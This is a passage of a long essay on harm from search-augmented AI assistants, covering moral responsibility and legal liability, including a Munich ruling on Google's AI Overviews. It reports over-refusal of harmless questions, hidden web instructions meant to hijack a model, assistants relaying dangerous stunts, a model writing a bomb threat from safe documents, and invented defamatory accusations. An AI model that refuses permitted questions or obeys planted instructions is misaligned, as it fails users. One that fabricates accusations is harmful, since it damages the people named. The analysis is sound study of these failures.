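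Llama-3.1-8B refused 53.4% of the harmless questions, and Qwen1.5-7B refused 4.7%. A Llama model refused questions about chemistry most often, followed by medicine and law. Refusals became more common as the number of harmful passages increased. Some mixtures contained only harmful passages, so 53.4% is not an estimate for ordinary web searches. But the pattern suggests that false alarms would affect some users, including people with urgent questions about medicines or chemicals, much more than others.

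Maskey and colleagues reduced the refusals by changing the model's internal state, the numbers it computes as it writes. They averaged these numbers over harmless questions the model had answered, averaged them again over harmless questions it had refused, and subtracted the refused average from the answered one. The result is a direction v, which they added to the state h for each new token:

h′ = h + αv

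Here α sets the strength of the push. Over-refusal fell to 4.3% for Llama and to zero for Qwen. But Maskey and colleagues chose the settings using some questions from the test set, so the method may work less well on new ones. Pushing a model away from refusal could also make it answer harmful requests, which these figures don't measure because they cover only harmless questions.

### What the developers' rules say

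An operator can also put safety instructions in the prompt, but Yu and colleagues found that these did not fully reverse the drop in refusals that retrieval caused. Developers also have longer documents that describe how their models should behave in general.

The first edition of OpenAI's Model Spec, from 2024, describes the output of tools such as web search as containing "untrusted data" and requires a model to treat any instructions in it as information, not orders (quoted in Mowshowitz, *On OpenAI's Model Spec*). The October 2025 edition lists following malicious instructions hidden in a website among the risks that a model should avoid (OpenAI, *Model Spec*, 2025).

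OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026 around five values, including minimising harm and being honest. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes an updated chain of command, the rules for deciding which instructions apply when they conflict. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) calls the new edition "philosophically and practically similar" to the old one, so the principle about untrusted data has probably survived. OpenAI said its current models do not yet fully reflect the new edition, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026).

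The 2024 rule mainly protects the assistant from being hijacked. If a web page contains a hidden order to reveal the user's emails, the model should ignore it. The penny challenge was a different problem, because Alexa passed the instruction on to a child rather than obeying it. A model could follow the rule by treating the vinegar tip as information and still repeat it to someone with a mossy patio.

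Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, addresses source quality more directly, calling for "appropriate skepticism toward content from low-quality or unreliable websites". The Media Research Center (2026), a conservative American media watchdog, quoted this passage and criticised the constitution as a possible threat to free speech. The constitution's introduction acknowledges that Claude's behaviour might not always match the document's ideals.

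The model first has to recognise an unreliable site. In one test, NewsGuard found that Claude had cited a site from the Pravda network as evidence for a report that the French magazine Le Point never published. A rule about scepticism gives developers a training goal, but an operator still needs a block list or another check for sites the model fails to recognise.

### Refuse, warn, restore or replace

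When a check finds a problem, the operator must decide what to give the user instead. Refusing is the simplest option and often the right one for a harmful request. For the patio question, a refusal would prevent the assistant from recommending the gas, but the user might search the web and find the same forum post. A refusal could be dangerous for someone who has already mixed the two liquids and asks what to do.

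A flat refusal isn't always safer than a helpful answer. Zhan and colleagues trained a version of their 7B agent with no reward for helpfulness or safe queries. On the Red-teaming Resistance Benchmark, this version gave harmful answers to 3.0% of requests, compared with 2.2% for the full method, and its safe answers scored 1.84 out of 4 for helpfulness, compared with 2.69. On WildTeaming, it gave fewer harmful answers (0.3% compared with 1.9%) but was again less helpful.

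A warning works well for the vinegar tip if it is specific, such as "Don't add vinegar to bleach, because the mixture produces a poisonous gas." A warning does much less for an insult, which still hurts, or for a false accusation, which still reaches another person. A note that bomb threats are illegal doesn't make a finished threat any less usable.

When the source already contains the warning, as the penny article did, the natural remedy is to restore that context. Anthropic leaves part of this work to users. Its *Claude is providing incorrect or misleading responses* advises them to review the cited pages, which may contain important context that the answer lacks. An operator that has already retrieved the warning can include it in the answer so that users don't have to look for it.

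If the source is wrong, the assistant needs another one. A guide from a bleach manufacturer could replace the forum post and give the user a safe way to clean the patio. A better source doesn't help when the request itself is harmful, because accurate information makes the harm worse. For an accusation against a private person, there may be no better source, and the assistant should leave the accusation out.

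Each of these repairs except a fixed refusal produces a new draft, which can contain new mistakes and must also be checked. The operator therefore has to limit the number of attempts and decide what happens when they run out. If the attempts run out on the patio question, the assistant could say that it found no cleaning method it could recommend and warn against mixing bleach with vinegar.

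## Who is morally responsible: author, developer, operator and user

Even an operator that runs all these checks will sometimes give a user a harmful answer. Whoever deserves blame, if anyone does, need not be the party that has to explain what happened and put it right. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, follow the philosopher Joel Feinberg in blaming people whose faulty actions caused the harm. They hold more people accountable, including some who didn't directly cause the harm but can explain it.

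An operator that wants to avoid both can say that it was only the messenger:

1. Whoever only passes on another person's words does not assert them.
2. An assistant only passes on other people's words.
3. So its operator is not responsible for those words.

People accept this excuse in ordinary life. Nobody blames a postman for delivering a threatening letter.

### Rumours and quoted threats

The first premise is doubtful when the words are a rumour. Suppose a man tells his neighbours, "I heard that the gardener at number 12 steals from customers." Strictly speaking, he has asserted only that he heard it, but he chose to repeat it, and the neighbours will assume he thinks it may be true. If the rumour is false, the gardener could lose as many customers as if the man had accused the gardener directly.

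Repeating someone's words usually involves taking an attitude towards them. *Interactive Footing* (2007) analyses a conversation in which a woman retells a remark by her husband and also takes a stance on what he did by making it.

The premise is more plausible for a newspaper that quotes a threat against a mayor. The newspaper isn't threatening anyone, and the quotation marks and the rest of the article make this clear. Still, its editors decided to print the threat, and if they also printed the mayor's home address, they couldn't defend themselves by pointing out that someone else made the threat. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?*, note that a newspaper is responsible for the quotes it selects as well as for its own words.

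The conclusion doesn't follow even if both premises are true, because it also needs the premise that people are responsible only for what they assert. That premise is false, since someone who hands a toddler a knife is responsible for the resulting injury without having asserted anything. *The Mutations of Machine Speech* (2026) describes a legal approach that treats AI output as a product rather than as speech. Under that approach, it hardly matters who asserted the words.

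The messenger argument is partly right. Amazon didn't want anyone to kill their foster parents, and it would be unfair to treat the company as if it had expressed that wish. The reasonable complaint is that Amazon was careless about what its customers would hear.

### Animator, author and principal

The second premise depends on what "passing on" means. In *Forms of Talk*, the sociologist Goffman (1981) divided the ordinary idea of a speaker into three roles. The animator produces the sounds. The author selects the sentiments and the words that express them. The principal is the person "who is committed to what the words say". In most conversation one person has all three roles, but someone who reads a deposition aloud is only the animator. In *Participation*, Goodwin (2004) gives the example of a press secretary who delivers a statement by a speech writer on behalf of a head of state.

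Suppose an assistant answers a question about moss with a sentence copied from a forum. The assistant is the animator and the forum member is the author, so the second premise is nearly true. But unlike a postman, a retrieval system chooses which of many texts to deliver, and it can cut out the paragraph that says the rest is a joke.

Goffman's work also helps explain why a line from a news article became an instruction in the penny case. He points out that people usually take a bare command such as "Shut the window" to express what the speaker wants, but they take it as a quotation if someone has just asked what another person said. If the girl had asked what was in the article about the challenge, the same line would have been a report, though still an incomplete one.

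When a model paraphrases a forum member's post, the two share the author's role, because the model chooses the words that express the member's sentiment. If the model changes "might kill moss" to "kills moss", the extra confidence comes from the model.

When an assistant combines sources, the resulting advice may have no outside author. If one page recommends bleach for moss, another recommends vinegar, and the assistant tells the user to mix them, the second premise is false because neither page said to mix them.

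It is harder to say who the principal is, in Goffman's sense of the party committed to what is said. A shop is committed to its chatbot's explanation of its returns policy, but a company that offers a general assistant has no position on a topic such as moss. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, argue that most chatbot conversations have no clear principal, unlike a recorded "Please mind the gap" or a fine issued by a police department's AI system. The operator may therefore not be committed to the answer, but it still built or bought the system that produced it.

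### Can a language model assert anything?

If no human is asserting the sentence, perhaps the model itself is. Williams and Bayne give three reasons to take this idea seriously. First, being informative is arguably part of a chatbot's function. Second, chatbots seem to ask, warn and tell stories as well as make claims, and people worry about falsehoods in only some of these cases. Third, chatbots defend, explain and withdraw their statements much as people do.

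However, asserting something seems to require understanding it, having beliefs and intentions, keeping track of what the listener thinks, and being subject to the norms of assertion. Williams and Bayne conclude that chatbots have some of these features to a limited degree. They call what chatbots do proto-assertion and compare it to a toddler answering "zoo!" when asked what they did today.

*AI assertion* (Butlin and Viebahn, 2025) sets two requirements for being an asserter. An asserter's outputs must have the function of describing the world, and the people it deals with must be able to sanction it. Models trained to give correct answers may meet the first requirement but fail the second. Williams and Bayne quote the paper's example of a thermometer that recalibrates itself after enough people press its complaint button. The thermometer responds to criticism, but losing credibility isn't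 bad for it.

Others reach similar conclusions for different reasons. In *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, Almotahari (2025) argues that language models are not cooperative partners in conversation, because cooperative speakers are owed a kind of respect that nobody owes a model. *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can’t Perform Speech Acts* (2026) argues that models can't understand causal relations, and so can't understand other minds or perform speech acts.

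A parallel debate concerns testimony, or learning from what others tell us. *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony* finds that accepted theories commonly exclude speaking machines. According to *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026), a model trained on text inherits the products of human testimony but not the standing of someone who testifies, because it isn't a speaker who takes responsibility.

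Whether or not a model can assert things, its operator isn't excused from responsibility. If a model can't assert, it can't take the blame either, so people have to look elsewhere for who is responsible. The philosopher Philip Nickel, whose view Williams and Bayne discuss, compares speaking machines to an eight-year-old whose father sends her to buy flour. She does the talking, but her father is responsible for the request. Nickel allows that in some cases nobody may be responsible for a machine's speech. If a future model could assert things in the full sense, its operator would be like an employer, who remains responsible for how staff are selected, trained and supervised.

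Butlin and Viebahn's second requirement also suggests that complaints should go to the company that sells the model, because losing credibility is bad for the company but not for the model.

### The control argument

A better way to assign responsibility is to ask what each party could have done. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* explains that it makes no sense to blame a person for an accident she could not have avoided by acting differently. Operators usually could have acted differently:

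1. The operator chose the sources, the method of selecting text and the way of presenting it.
2. It could foresee harm of this kind.
3. It could have made the harm less likely at a reasonable cost.
4. Anyone who is in that position and does nothing is responsible for the resulting harm.

This argument applies equally to quotations and new text, so it doesn't matter whether the operator asserted anything. Its second step is also fairly easy to establish. Tech Policy Press's *AI Companies Should Be Liable for the Illegal Conduct of AI Chatbots* points out that people will predictably ask chatbots medical and legal questions and act on the answers.

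In the third step, what counts as "a reasonable cost" depends on the topic. Suppose that one answer in a million about household chemicals causes an injury that costs $50,000, an average of 5 cents per answer. A check that prevents 90% of these injuries saves 4.5 cents per answer. If the check costs 0.1 cents to run and also blocks 1% of harmless answers, each worth 50 cents to users, its total cost is 0.6 cents per answer, so the operator should use it. For film trivia, where perhaps one answer in a billion leads to such an injury, the same check would save only 0.0045 cents per answer and wouldn't be worth running. These figures are invented and putting a price on an injury is crude, but an operator has to make this kind of judgement, even if only implicitly.

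One objection is that no company can prevent every mistake when it answers billions of questions. Schneier and Sanders estimate that Google gives 16,000 erroneous summaries every second, based on 5 trillion searches a year and an error rate of about 10%. They assume that every search produces a summary. In Pew's American data from March 2025, about 18% of searches did, which would reduce the figure to roughly 2,900 a second. Most of these errors are harmless, but there are still far too many for people to review.

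Scale is a good excuse for an individual mistake that got past sensible precautions, but a poor one for not having those precautions, since the operator chose to serve that many people and one improvement to the system protects all of them. The operator of a very large service can also spread the cost of a check over more answers than a small operator can.

An assistant might use only five passages in an answer, and the operator can check those or restrict where they come from. So although operators can also object, correctly, that nobody can vet the open web, they don't need to vet all of it.

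The objection about access to disagreeable material is harder to answer. A historian may need a Nazi speech, and a voter may want to know what an extremist candidate said. If operators had to answer for every unpleasant sentence, they would remove a lot of material that adults have good reasons to read. The control argument can account for much of this because lost access is one of the drawbacks weighed in its third step. Often the operator can keep the material and change how it is presented, for example by making clear that the text is a speech. Users lose little, however, if the operator blocks a suggestion that a child touch a live plug.

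Schneier and Sanders acknowledge that AI lawyers and doctors may not be profitable if companies are held responsible for what their products say, and write that they are "OK with this outcome". They seem to accept this too quickly. If an operator withdraws a medical assistant, patients who have no doctor nearby also lose, and some of them might have been better off with an imperfect assistant than with nothing.

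### Many hands

Several companies and many employees may have contributed to one bad answer, although this section has so far treated the operator as a single company with full control. Cooper and colleagues, including Helen Nissenbaum, revisit the problem of many hands, which Nissenbaum applied to computing in 1996. When many people contribute to an accident, the most visible cause is often far from the people who made the important decisions.

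Nissenbaum found this problem at four levels. Companies make software without any one person being responsible for every decision. Different groups within a company write different parts. The finished program depends on other programs, and the hardware may be at fault too. Language models add another level, because an operator may build on a model that many people made.

In the penny case, Microsoft's search engine may have chosen the page and Amazon's system the sentence. Microsoft could blame Amazon by pointing out that the page contained a warning, and Amazon could blame Microsoft for supplying the result it read out.

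Cooper and colleagues argue that tracing such harms is "an addressable technical challenge, not an insurmountable epistemological barrier". For an assistant, much of the solution is to log the search query, the retrieved text, the prompt and the draft answer. Undark (2026) proposes an "answerability chain" for AI agents to establish who authorised an action, who could have prevented it and who must answer for it.

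Good records aren't enough to determine how to divide the blame, but one party's responsibility doesn't shrink just because others share it. If two lifeguards both ignore a drowning swimmer, neither is only half responsible. Similarly, Microsoft and Amazon could each be fully responsible for failing to take a precaution within its control. As the operator, Amazon also has a particular duty to the user, who dealt with Alexa and can't be expected to know which supplier did what. Amazon can apologise and fix the problem before arguing with Microsoft about who was at fault.

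Nissenbaum also described ways of avoiding blame that are still common. A company can call an error a bug, as if bugs were unavoidable, or it can blame the computer, which she compared to blaming the bullet for a shooting. Cooper and colleagues warn that statistical models make the first excuse more believable, because some error is unavoidable. But an operator that knows its system's error rate and launches it anyway has made a decision that it can be asked to justify.

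When an automated system fails, blame can also fall on whoever was closest to the accident. Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position the "moral crumple zone", a term discussed by AIhub. A notice telling users to check every answer can put them in that position. Character.AI, a chatbot company, implied in its response to a lawsuit that the user was responsible, according to *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025).

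### The responsibility gap

When many people contribute to a harm, someone is responsible but may be hard to identify. Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that no one is responsible for the harm some machines cause.

He starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control. Someone who burns down their house with an ordinary candle is responsible, because everyone knows how candles behave, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. An operating manual, whether written or simply understood, transfers control to the user by describing what the device will do.

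This arrangement fails for machines that learn. One of Matthias's examples is a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office building and leaves an executive stuck on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since installation, and the building's owner couldn't have either. Matthias thinks society can't do without such machines and therefore faces a responsibility gap.

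An operator could apply this to an answer produced by retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The operator didn't write the retrieved text, which may be only an hour old, and can't predict the sentence the model will write from it.

An operator can be responsible for a harmful sentence without being able to predict it. A brewery that knows one bottle in 10,000 will explode is responsible for selling them, even though it can't say which one will. Matthias anticipates this argument and rejects it in a note, saying that statistics on how well lifts perform are no guarantee against errors and so don't help to settle who is responsible. He is right if the aim is to find someone who chose the particular error, but the statistics are what matter for finding someone who chose to expose people to the risk.

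Matthias makes a similar concession in another note, where he accepts that the lift manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without properly advertising the dangers. He calls this "a different point", but it is the main point in many complaints about assistants.

His claim that society can't do without these machines is also weaker here. He had in mind tasks such as diagnosing lung cancer in rural areas that have no experienced pathologist. Nobody would have suffered if Alexa had told the girl that it had no challenge for her.

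Other critics doubt that the gap exists. Löhr reports in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* that they regard such cases as ordinary accidents, or as cases in which the company should have tested more. Löhr himself thinks chatbots create a new gap. Someone who makes a false statement owes something, such as an apology, to the particular person who relied on it. A chatbot can print "I apologize!" but doesn't seem able to owe anything, and Löhr argues that its owner can't simply take its place. He would rather broaden the idea of responsibility to include the chatbot than deny that it speaks.

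This describes the frustration of arguing with a chatbot well, but it is a less convincing reason to hold the chatbot responsible, because a program's apology doesn't pay for medical treatment or change the next answer. A company can do both, and it can also apologise to the customer, as companies do when a receptionist gives someone the wrong information.

*Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) cites similar international guidance: a UNESCO recommendation that responsibility must ultimately rest with humans, and World Health Organization guidance that calls for clear roles, records of decisions and ways to complain. Matthias's view now seems to involve companies more directly. In The Irish Times (2023), he said closing the gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple.

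Reasonable precautions will not prevent every harm. Matthias observes that society often shares the cost of such accidents through taxes and insurance. With a commercial assistant, it seems fairer for the cost to fall first on the company that earns money from the answers than on the person who was hurt. Benefit therefore matters alongside foresight and control, although it gives the company a reason to pay for the damage without proving that it did wrong.

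### The Reddit quotation

In the foster parents case, both the student team and Amazon could foresee the problem. Forum users are often abusive, and Amazon had given the teams a list of offensive words because it expected trouble. The team had the most direct control, since it chose Reddit as a source and built the filter. But Amazon designed the competition, decided when the bots were ready for the public, and delivered them in Alexa's voice. It could have tested them longer or kept Reddit quotations out of the first public version.

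The team benefited from customers' ratings, and Amazon benefited from a large public test of its technology. Amazon deserves more of the responsibility because it had more money and experience than the students, and because customers had chosen to deal with Amazon. The students should still have filtered content better, but they were learning, and Amazon's own engineers hadn't solved the problem either.

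The author's responsibility depends on the post, which Amazon never published. If the line was an obvious joke in a thread of jokes, the author did nothing wrong to the Alexa user who later heard it. Someone who wrote it to a real foster child did something terrible to that child, but not to the Alexa user. Either way, the author could not have expected Alexa to repeat it.

The customer owed nothing, except perhaps ordinary patience with a beta version. A warning that a product is unfinished prepares people for silly or irrelevant replies, not for an instruction to kill their family. The angry review was useful to other customers, but the customer had no duty to write it.

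### The penny challenge

Amazon's responsibility is clearer in the penny case. Children will ask questions of a speaker in a family home, and an excerpt can obviously leave out a warning that comes two sentences later. Reading out the whole passage would have taken only a few more seconds. Amazon could also have kept requests for challenges away from the open web, and it changed the answer so quickly that at least this fix seems to have been easy. Microsoft shares the responsibility if its search engine supplied the page without any check for dangerous stunts, though it didn't decide to read a child only one sentence of it.

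Our Community Now, which published the article, had warned its readers plainly, but it could have done slightly better. Search engines were already showing excerpts in 2020, so a careful editor might have put the warning first or left out exactly how far to insert the plug. Writers who describe dangerous stunts owe their readers this care. But they can't be expected to make every sentence safe on its own, because news about danger would then be almost impossible to write.

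The ten-year-old had no obligations, and her mother had a parent's normal duty to supervise a child of that age, which she met by shouting at the speaker. Amazon was lucky that the mother was in the room. If she had been elsewhere, Amazon would have been just as careless, but people would probably have blamed it much more.

### The bomb threat

The unsafe answer written from safe documents comes from an experiment, so nobody offered it to the public. Suppose an operator launches the same model with a web search tool, and a user asks it for a bomb threat to send to a school. The model fetches the guide to evacuating a building and writes the threat.

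The user is the most to blame because they wanted a threat. Sending it would be a further wrong, and that decision would be theirs alone. Intentions matter, since the researchers typed the same request to make models safer. A user who intends to threaten a school has a duty to the school not to ask for the threat, and a user who gets one by accident has a duty not to send it.

The user's guilt doesn't excuse the companies, because the people in the school never agreed to anything. The developer could have trained the model to keep refusing when its prompt contains a document. Before 2025 the developer might have said it didn't know about this weakness, but the published experiments have made that much harder to believe. If the model is open, the developer can't withdraw copies that others have downloaded, so the operator has more of the control.

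The operator can choose a different model or filter the finished answer. Filtering worked well in the tests by Nawal and colleagues, although it raised many false alarms. An operator that skipped the filter to save money would share the blame for the threat. One that used a good filter that happened to miss the threat would deserve much less blame, but it would still owe the school an explanation and have to fix the problem promptly.

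The fire-safety trainer has no obligation to anyone in this case. The guide was accurate, useful and written for people who might receive such a threat, and rewriting it to suit a badly trained model could make it worse for those readers.

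## Who is legally liable for repeated and generated statements

People who want a company to withdraw an answer, or to pay for the harm it caused, need a legal rule as well as a moral argument. Most of the rules on false accusations are older than the internet and depend on who made a statement, who passed it on, and what each of them knew.

### Publishers, distributors and hosts

A statement is defamatory if it harms the reputation of an identifiable person or company. At least one other person must have received it, and truth is a defence.

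The common law, which courts use in England, the United States and most of Canada, distinguishes between the people who spread a defamatory statement. A publisher, such as a newspaper, decides what to print and is liable for it much as the original speaker is. A distributor, such as a bookshop, passes on works it hasn't reviewed and is usually liable only if it knew or had reason to know that they were defamatory. A host, which is a newer category, stores text that other people post. The company behind a gardening forum is an example.

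Repeating a defamatory statement can itself be defamation. If a newspaper prints "A neighbour says the gardener steals from customers", it generally has to prove that the gardener steals, not just that a neighbour said so. Fair reports of court proceedings are one exception, but naming the source is not enough. Under this rule, the words "according to a forum member" wouldn't protect an assistant's operator.

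Online forums did not fit these categories well. In 1991 a federal court in New York treated the online service CompuServe as a distributor because it hadn't reviewed what it carried. In 1995 a state court treated Prodigy, another online service, as a publisher, largely because it moderated its message boards. These rulings meant a company could reduce its liability by leaving abusive posts up, and the US Congress responded in 1996 with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act.

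### Section 230 and another person's information

In the words of Bloomberg Law's *California's TikTok Child Addiction Suit Gets Boost From Judge* (2026), Section 230 shields companies from liability over "comments, ads, pictures and videos on their platforms". The protection applies if three conditions are met:

1. The defendant provides or uses an interactive computer service, such as a website or search engine.
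2. The claim treats the defendant as the publisher or speaker of some information.
3. Somebody else provided that information.

An assistant that searches the web probably meets the first condition, and a defamation claim meets the second. Most of the argument is about the third. Under the statute, anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing information is its provider. A statement can therefore have two providers, and a company that helped develop it isn't protected.

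In a 2008 case about the flat-sharing site Roommates.com, a federal appeals court held that a website loses its protection from liability if it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful. Correcting a user's spelling doesn't count. As an example of an edit that does, the judges described removing "not" from a message saying that someone did not steal a work of art, which turns the message into an accusation.

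The protection is very strong for a company that adds nothing. Goldman's *Section 230 Preempts Predator Access Claims Against Apple, Snap, and Verizon* describes a case in which one man had created all the content at issue, and the court rejected claims of negligence, defective design and failure to warn. A Texas appeals court applied the same idea to republished newspaper articles. It described the law as generally barring defamation claims against someone who "merely passively permits" republication, according to Goldman's *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions* (2026).

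Section 230 normally still protects a website after someone complains about a user's post. A federal appeals court held in 1997, in a case against America Online, that the law covers distributors as well as publishers, and other courts have largely followed it. An American forum can therefore leave a false accusation online after the victim reports it, whereas a traditional bookshop would risk liability if it kept selling a book after a similar complaint.

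### A snippet, a paraphrase and an invented link

In the United States, Section 230 very probably protects an assistant's operator when the assistant shows a word-for-word excerpt from a forum, and it may do so even if the excerpt is misleading. Colin O'Kroley found that a Google search for his name produced a snippet with the words "indecency with a child", an ellipsis, and then his name. The two parts came from neighbouring entries in a list of Texas court cases, and his case had nothing to do with children. In 2016 a federal appeals court ruled for Google because the company had only displayed another party's text through an automated process.

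That result is hard to reconcile with the example of the missing "not", since a cut created the accusation in both cases. The judges seem to have been more forgiving of an automatic cut than they would have been of a deliberate one.

Liability for a paraphrase is less certain. Suppose a forum member writes, "I think the gardener at number 12 steals from customers", and an assistant answers, "The gardener at number 12 steals from customers, according to a forum." The operator can argue that the accusation came from the forum member and that rewording it added nothing unlawful. The gardener can reply that the operator is responsible for the sentence at least "in part" because its model wrote it. The gardener can also argue that the model turned a suspicion into a statement of fact by dropping "I think".

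The hardest answers for an operator to defend are those in which the assistant invents a link between two parties. One page might contain a fraud accusation against company A, and another might describe company B's products. If the assistant says that B takes part in A's fraud, no one else has made that accusation. The operator could argue that it came from the user's question or the training data, but that argument is weak if the user only asked whether B is honest and the training data never links the two companies.

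At a 2023 Supreme Court hearing in another case against Google, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that text written by AI can go beyond selecting or digesting other people's content and so fall outside Section 230. His remark was not a ruling, and even an operator without Section 230 protection loses only if the claimant also proves defamation.

### Two publishers and a search for "scam"

On 28 May 2026, the Munich Regional Court I decided a case (26 O 869/26) about an invented link between companies. The claimants were a publishing house with 12 brands and its subsidiary, which publishes books and magazines on technology and history (LG München I, 2026). The publishing house runs an online shop called Verlagshaus24.

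On 20 January 2026, somebody searched Google for the shop's name and "Betrugsmasche", a German word for a scam that Google's autocomplete had suggested. The AI Overview began with "Yes" and said that the business was known for dubious practices and often changed its name. It also connected the business with other companies' subscription traps and told readers to be extremely careful.

A search on 26 January produced a different text with a similar message, adding that customers received unexpected bills for "Premium Gold packages" after phone calls. Both answers cited an article in which a law firm warned about another business. The article didn't mention the publishers.

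The publishers' lawyers sent Google a letter on 2 February, also by email. Google replied that it couldn't process complaints at that address and referred them to an online form, which they used. On 10 February the search still produced much the same answer. On 24 February Google asked for more information. Later AI Overviews included a warning not to confuse the shop with the dubious business, the distinction the publishers had wanted.

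### Why the court treated the answer as Google's own

German law distinguishes between direct and indirect interferers. Vetrugno's *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks* explains that a search engine that only displays links is an indirect interferer and becomes liable once it has notice of an obvious violation. Google claimed this status for AI Overviews, arguing that it displayed other people's information automatically, didn't adopt it, and had never received notice of an obvious violation.

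The court held that Google was a direct interferer because the AI Overview was its own content. The overview had its own wording and structure, from the opening "Yes" to the advice at the end. Google had introduced the system, and only Google could influence its algorithms. Above all, the overview contained accusations that weren't in any of the linked pages.

Google relied on a 2018 decision in which Germany's Federal Court of Justice protected ordinary search engines. That court reasoned that people can't use the internet without search engines, and that a search engine can't investigate every page it lists. The Munich judges thought neither reason applied to AI Overviews, because people can still use the search links without them, and Google can compare its own text with the source pages without contacting their authors.

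They were also concerned about who else the publishers could sue. Neither the law firm nor the other websites had accused the publishers of anything. If Google had to act only on obvious violations, nobody would have to answer for an invented accusation that took some work to disprove. This argument is strongest for an invented link, because the victim of an accusation copied from a forum can at least try to find the person who posted it.

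The court left open whether Google's duty to check begins only after a complaint, because the publishers had already complained twice. But it rejected the idea that Google has to check only obvious violations. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), a law firm's analysis, suggests that this point may matter more to search companies than whose statement it was. The court didn't require Google to monitor every answer, but a company that receives a complaint may now have to compare the answer with its sources.

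The judgment also covers accusations that Google may have taken from customer reviews, such as the claim that the shop didn't unlock digital content customers had paid for. The court held that Google had made these accusations its own because it had formulated statements that didn't appear in that form in the reviews. On that reasoning, an operator could also be directly liable for a paraphrase.

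### Links, labels and the Digital Services Act

Google argued that its links showed readers where the information came from, and that people know they shouldn't trust AI blindly. The court answered that someone who makes a statement isn't normally excused just because readers could disprove it with further research. German courts already apply this principle to newspapers. A false headline on the front page can be unlawful even if the article inside corrects it, because some people read only the front page.

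The court found that nothing in the answer suggested it might be unreliable, so readers had no particular reason to check it, even though the text was headed "AI Overview" and a menu offered more information about the source. It added that the feature would be much less useful if everyone had to open all the links. The low click rates Pew measured support this view of readers, although the court relied on press law rather than studies of behaviour.

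Google also invoked the Digital Services Act, the European Union's main law on online platforms. Under Article 6, a host isn't liable for what its users store if it doesn't know that the material is illegal and removes it promptly after finding out. This exemption is the basis of notice and removal in Europe. The court held that Google couldn't rely on it because Google had done more than host other people's text. The Act also leaves national courts free to order a company to end a violation.

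### What the publishers won

The publishers won an order forbidding Google to repeat most of the accusations, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. They hadn't asked for compensation. Under German law, a court can issue an order like this without finding the company at fault, so the ruling doesn't show that Google would have to pay damages for the same answer.

The court treated "known for dubious business practices" as an opinion. German law protects even unreasonable opinions, but this one depended on a false connection with other companies. The judges also gave Google's freedom of expression less weight because an algorithm had produced the opinion and nobody at Google held it.

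Google had to show that damaging factual claims were probably true, and unverified customer reviews weren't enough. The publishers lost on the statement that they worked with a debt collection agency because it wasn't damaging enough to shift the burden of proof to Google. They also lost on another sentence because it didn't appear in either AI Overview.

The decision is a preliminary injunction, which a court grants on limited evidence before any full trial. *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable* (Foo, 2026) reported on 12 June that Google planned to appeal and regarded the case as being about "specific and narrow errors". The ruling was not yet final then, according to *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, 2026). No decision on the appeal appears to have been made by early December 2026.

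### Other German courts

Four days after the Munich ruling, a Berlin court ruled for Google against a company from a perfume group. The company had objected that AI answers named imitations of its scents and linked to their sellers. The Decoder's *Berlin court rules Google's AI Overviews are just a new search format* describes the two courts as reaching opposite conclusions on the same question.

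The legal question was narrower than in Munich. Under EU trademark law, the company had to show that Google used the brand names in its own commercial communication. LG Berlin II (2026) held that Google didn't, because it summarised websites that compared the perfumes and only created the technical conditions for presenting their content. The company had made clear that it wasn't suing Google for failing to act after a complaint.

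The websites in the Berlin case compared the perfumes, while no website in the Munich case linked the publishers to the scams. A higher court could therefore uphold both results, but it would be harder to uphold all of the reasoning. The Munich judges thought a summary's wording and structure helped to make it Google's own, while the Berlin judges saw a summary of other people's pages. The Decoder expects Google to cite the Berlin decision in its appeal (*Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable*, 2026).

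In an earlier case in Frankfurt, a group of doctors took a different route and used competition law to challenge an AI Overview about penis enlargement surgery. They argued that a dominant search engine was obstructing their business, as heise online's *Lawsuit against Google AI* explains. On 10 September 2025 the court rejected their application because the text was "ultimately not false" when read in full, according to PPC Land's *German court dismisses surgeons' AI Overview lawsuit*. But the judges thought it entirely possible for a false AI Overview to be an unlawful obstruction.

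The Frankfurt court therefore accepted a kind of liability in principle but found no false statement. In Munich, the publishers could document the falsehood. They sued over damage to their reputation, so Google's market power didn't matter.

Vetrugno mentions two more rulings. A Hamburg court applied personality rights to a chatbot's invented statement in September 2025. In May 2026 a higher court in Hamm applied unfair competition law to a chatbot and allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice. The consumer organisation Verbraucherzentrale NRW has published what is apparently the Hamm judgment. In that judgment, a clinic's chatbot had told a user that its two doctors, known as Rick and Nick, were specialists in aesthetic medicine, then offered an appointment.

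A clinic that answers questions about its own doctors is in a weaker legal position than a search engine that summarises strangers' pages, because the clinic knows its doctors' qualifications and the answer advertises its services. A ruling against the clinic would therefore support the Munich decision only indirectly.

### Starbuck v. Google

The activist Robby Starbuck is suing Google in Delaware over AI answers he calls "radioactive lies" (*Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*; Starbuck, 2025). His complaint lists 22 answers from August to October 2025, including false accusations of rape and stalking, an invented criminal record, and a claim that he took part in the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. He also alleges that Google's AI made up sources for its claims.

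Judge Meghan Adams (2026) denied Google's motion to dismiss *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* on 24 July. At that stage, a Delaware judge must assume that the claimant's factual allegations are true and ask whether the claimant could possibly win. She therefore didn't find that Google had defamed Starbuck, although Google hadn't argued that the answers were true.

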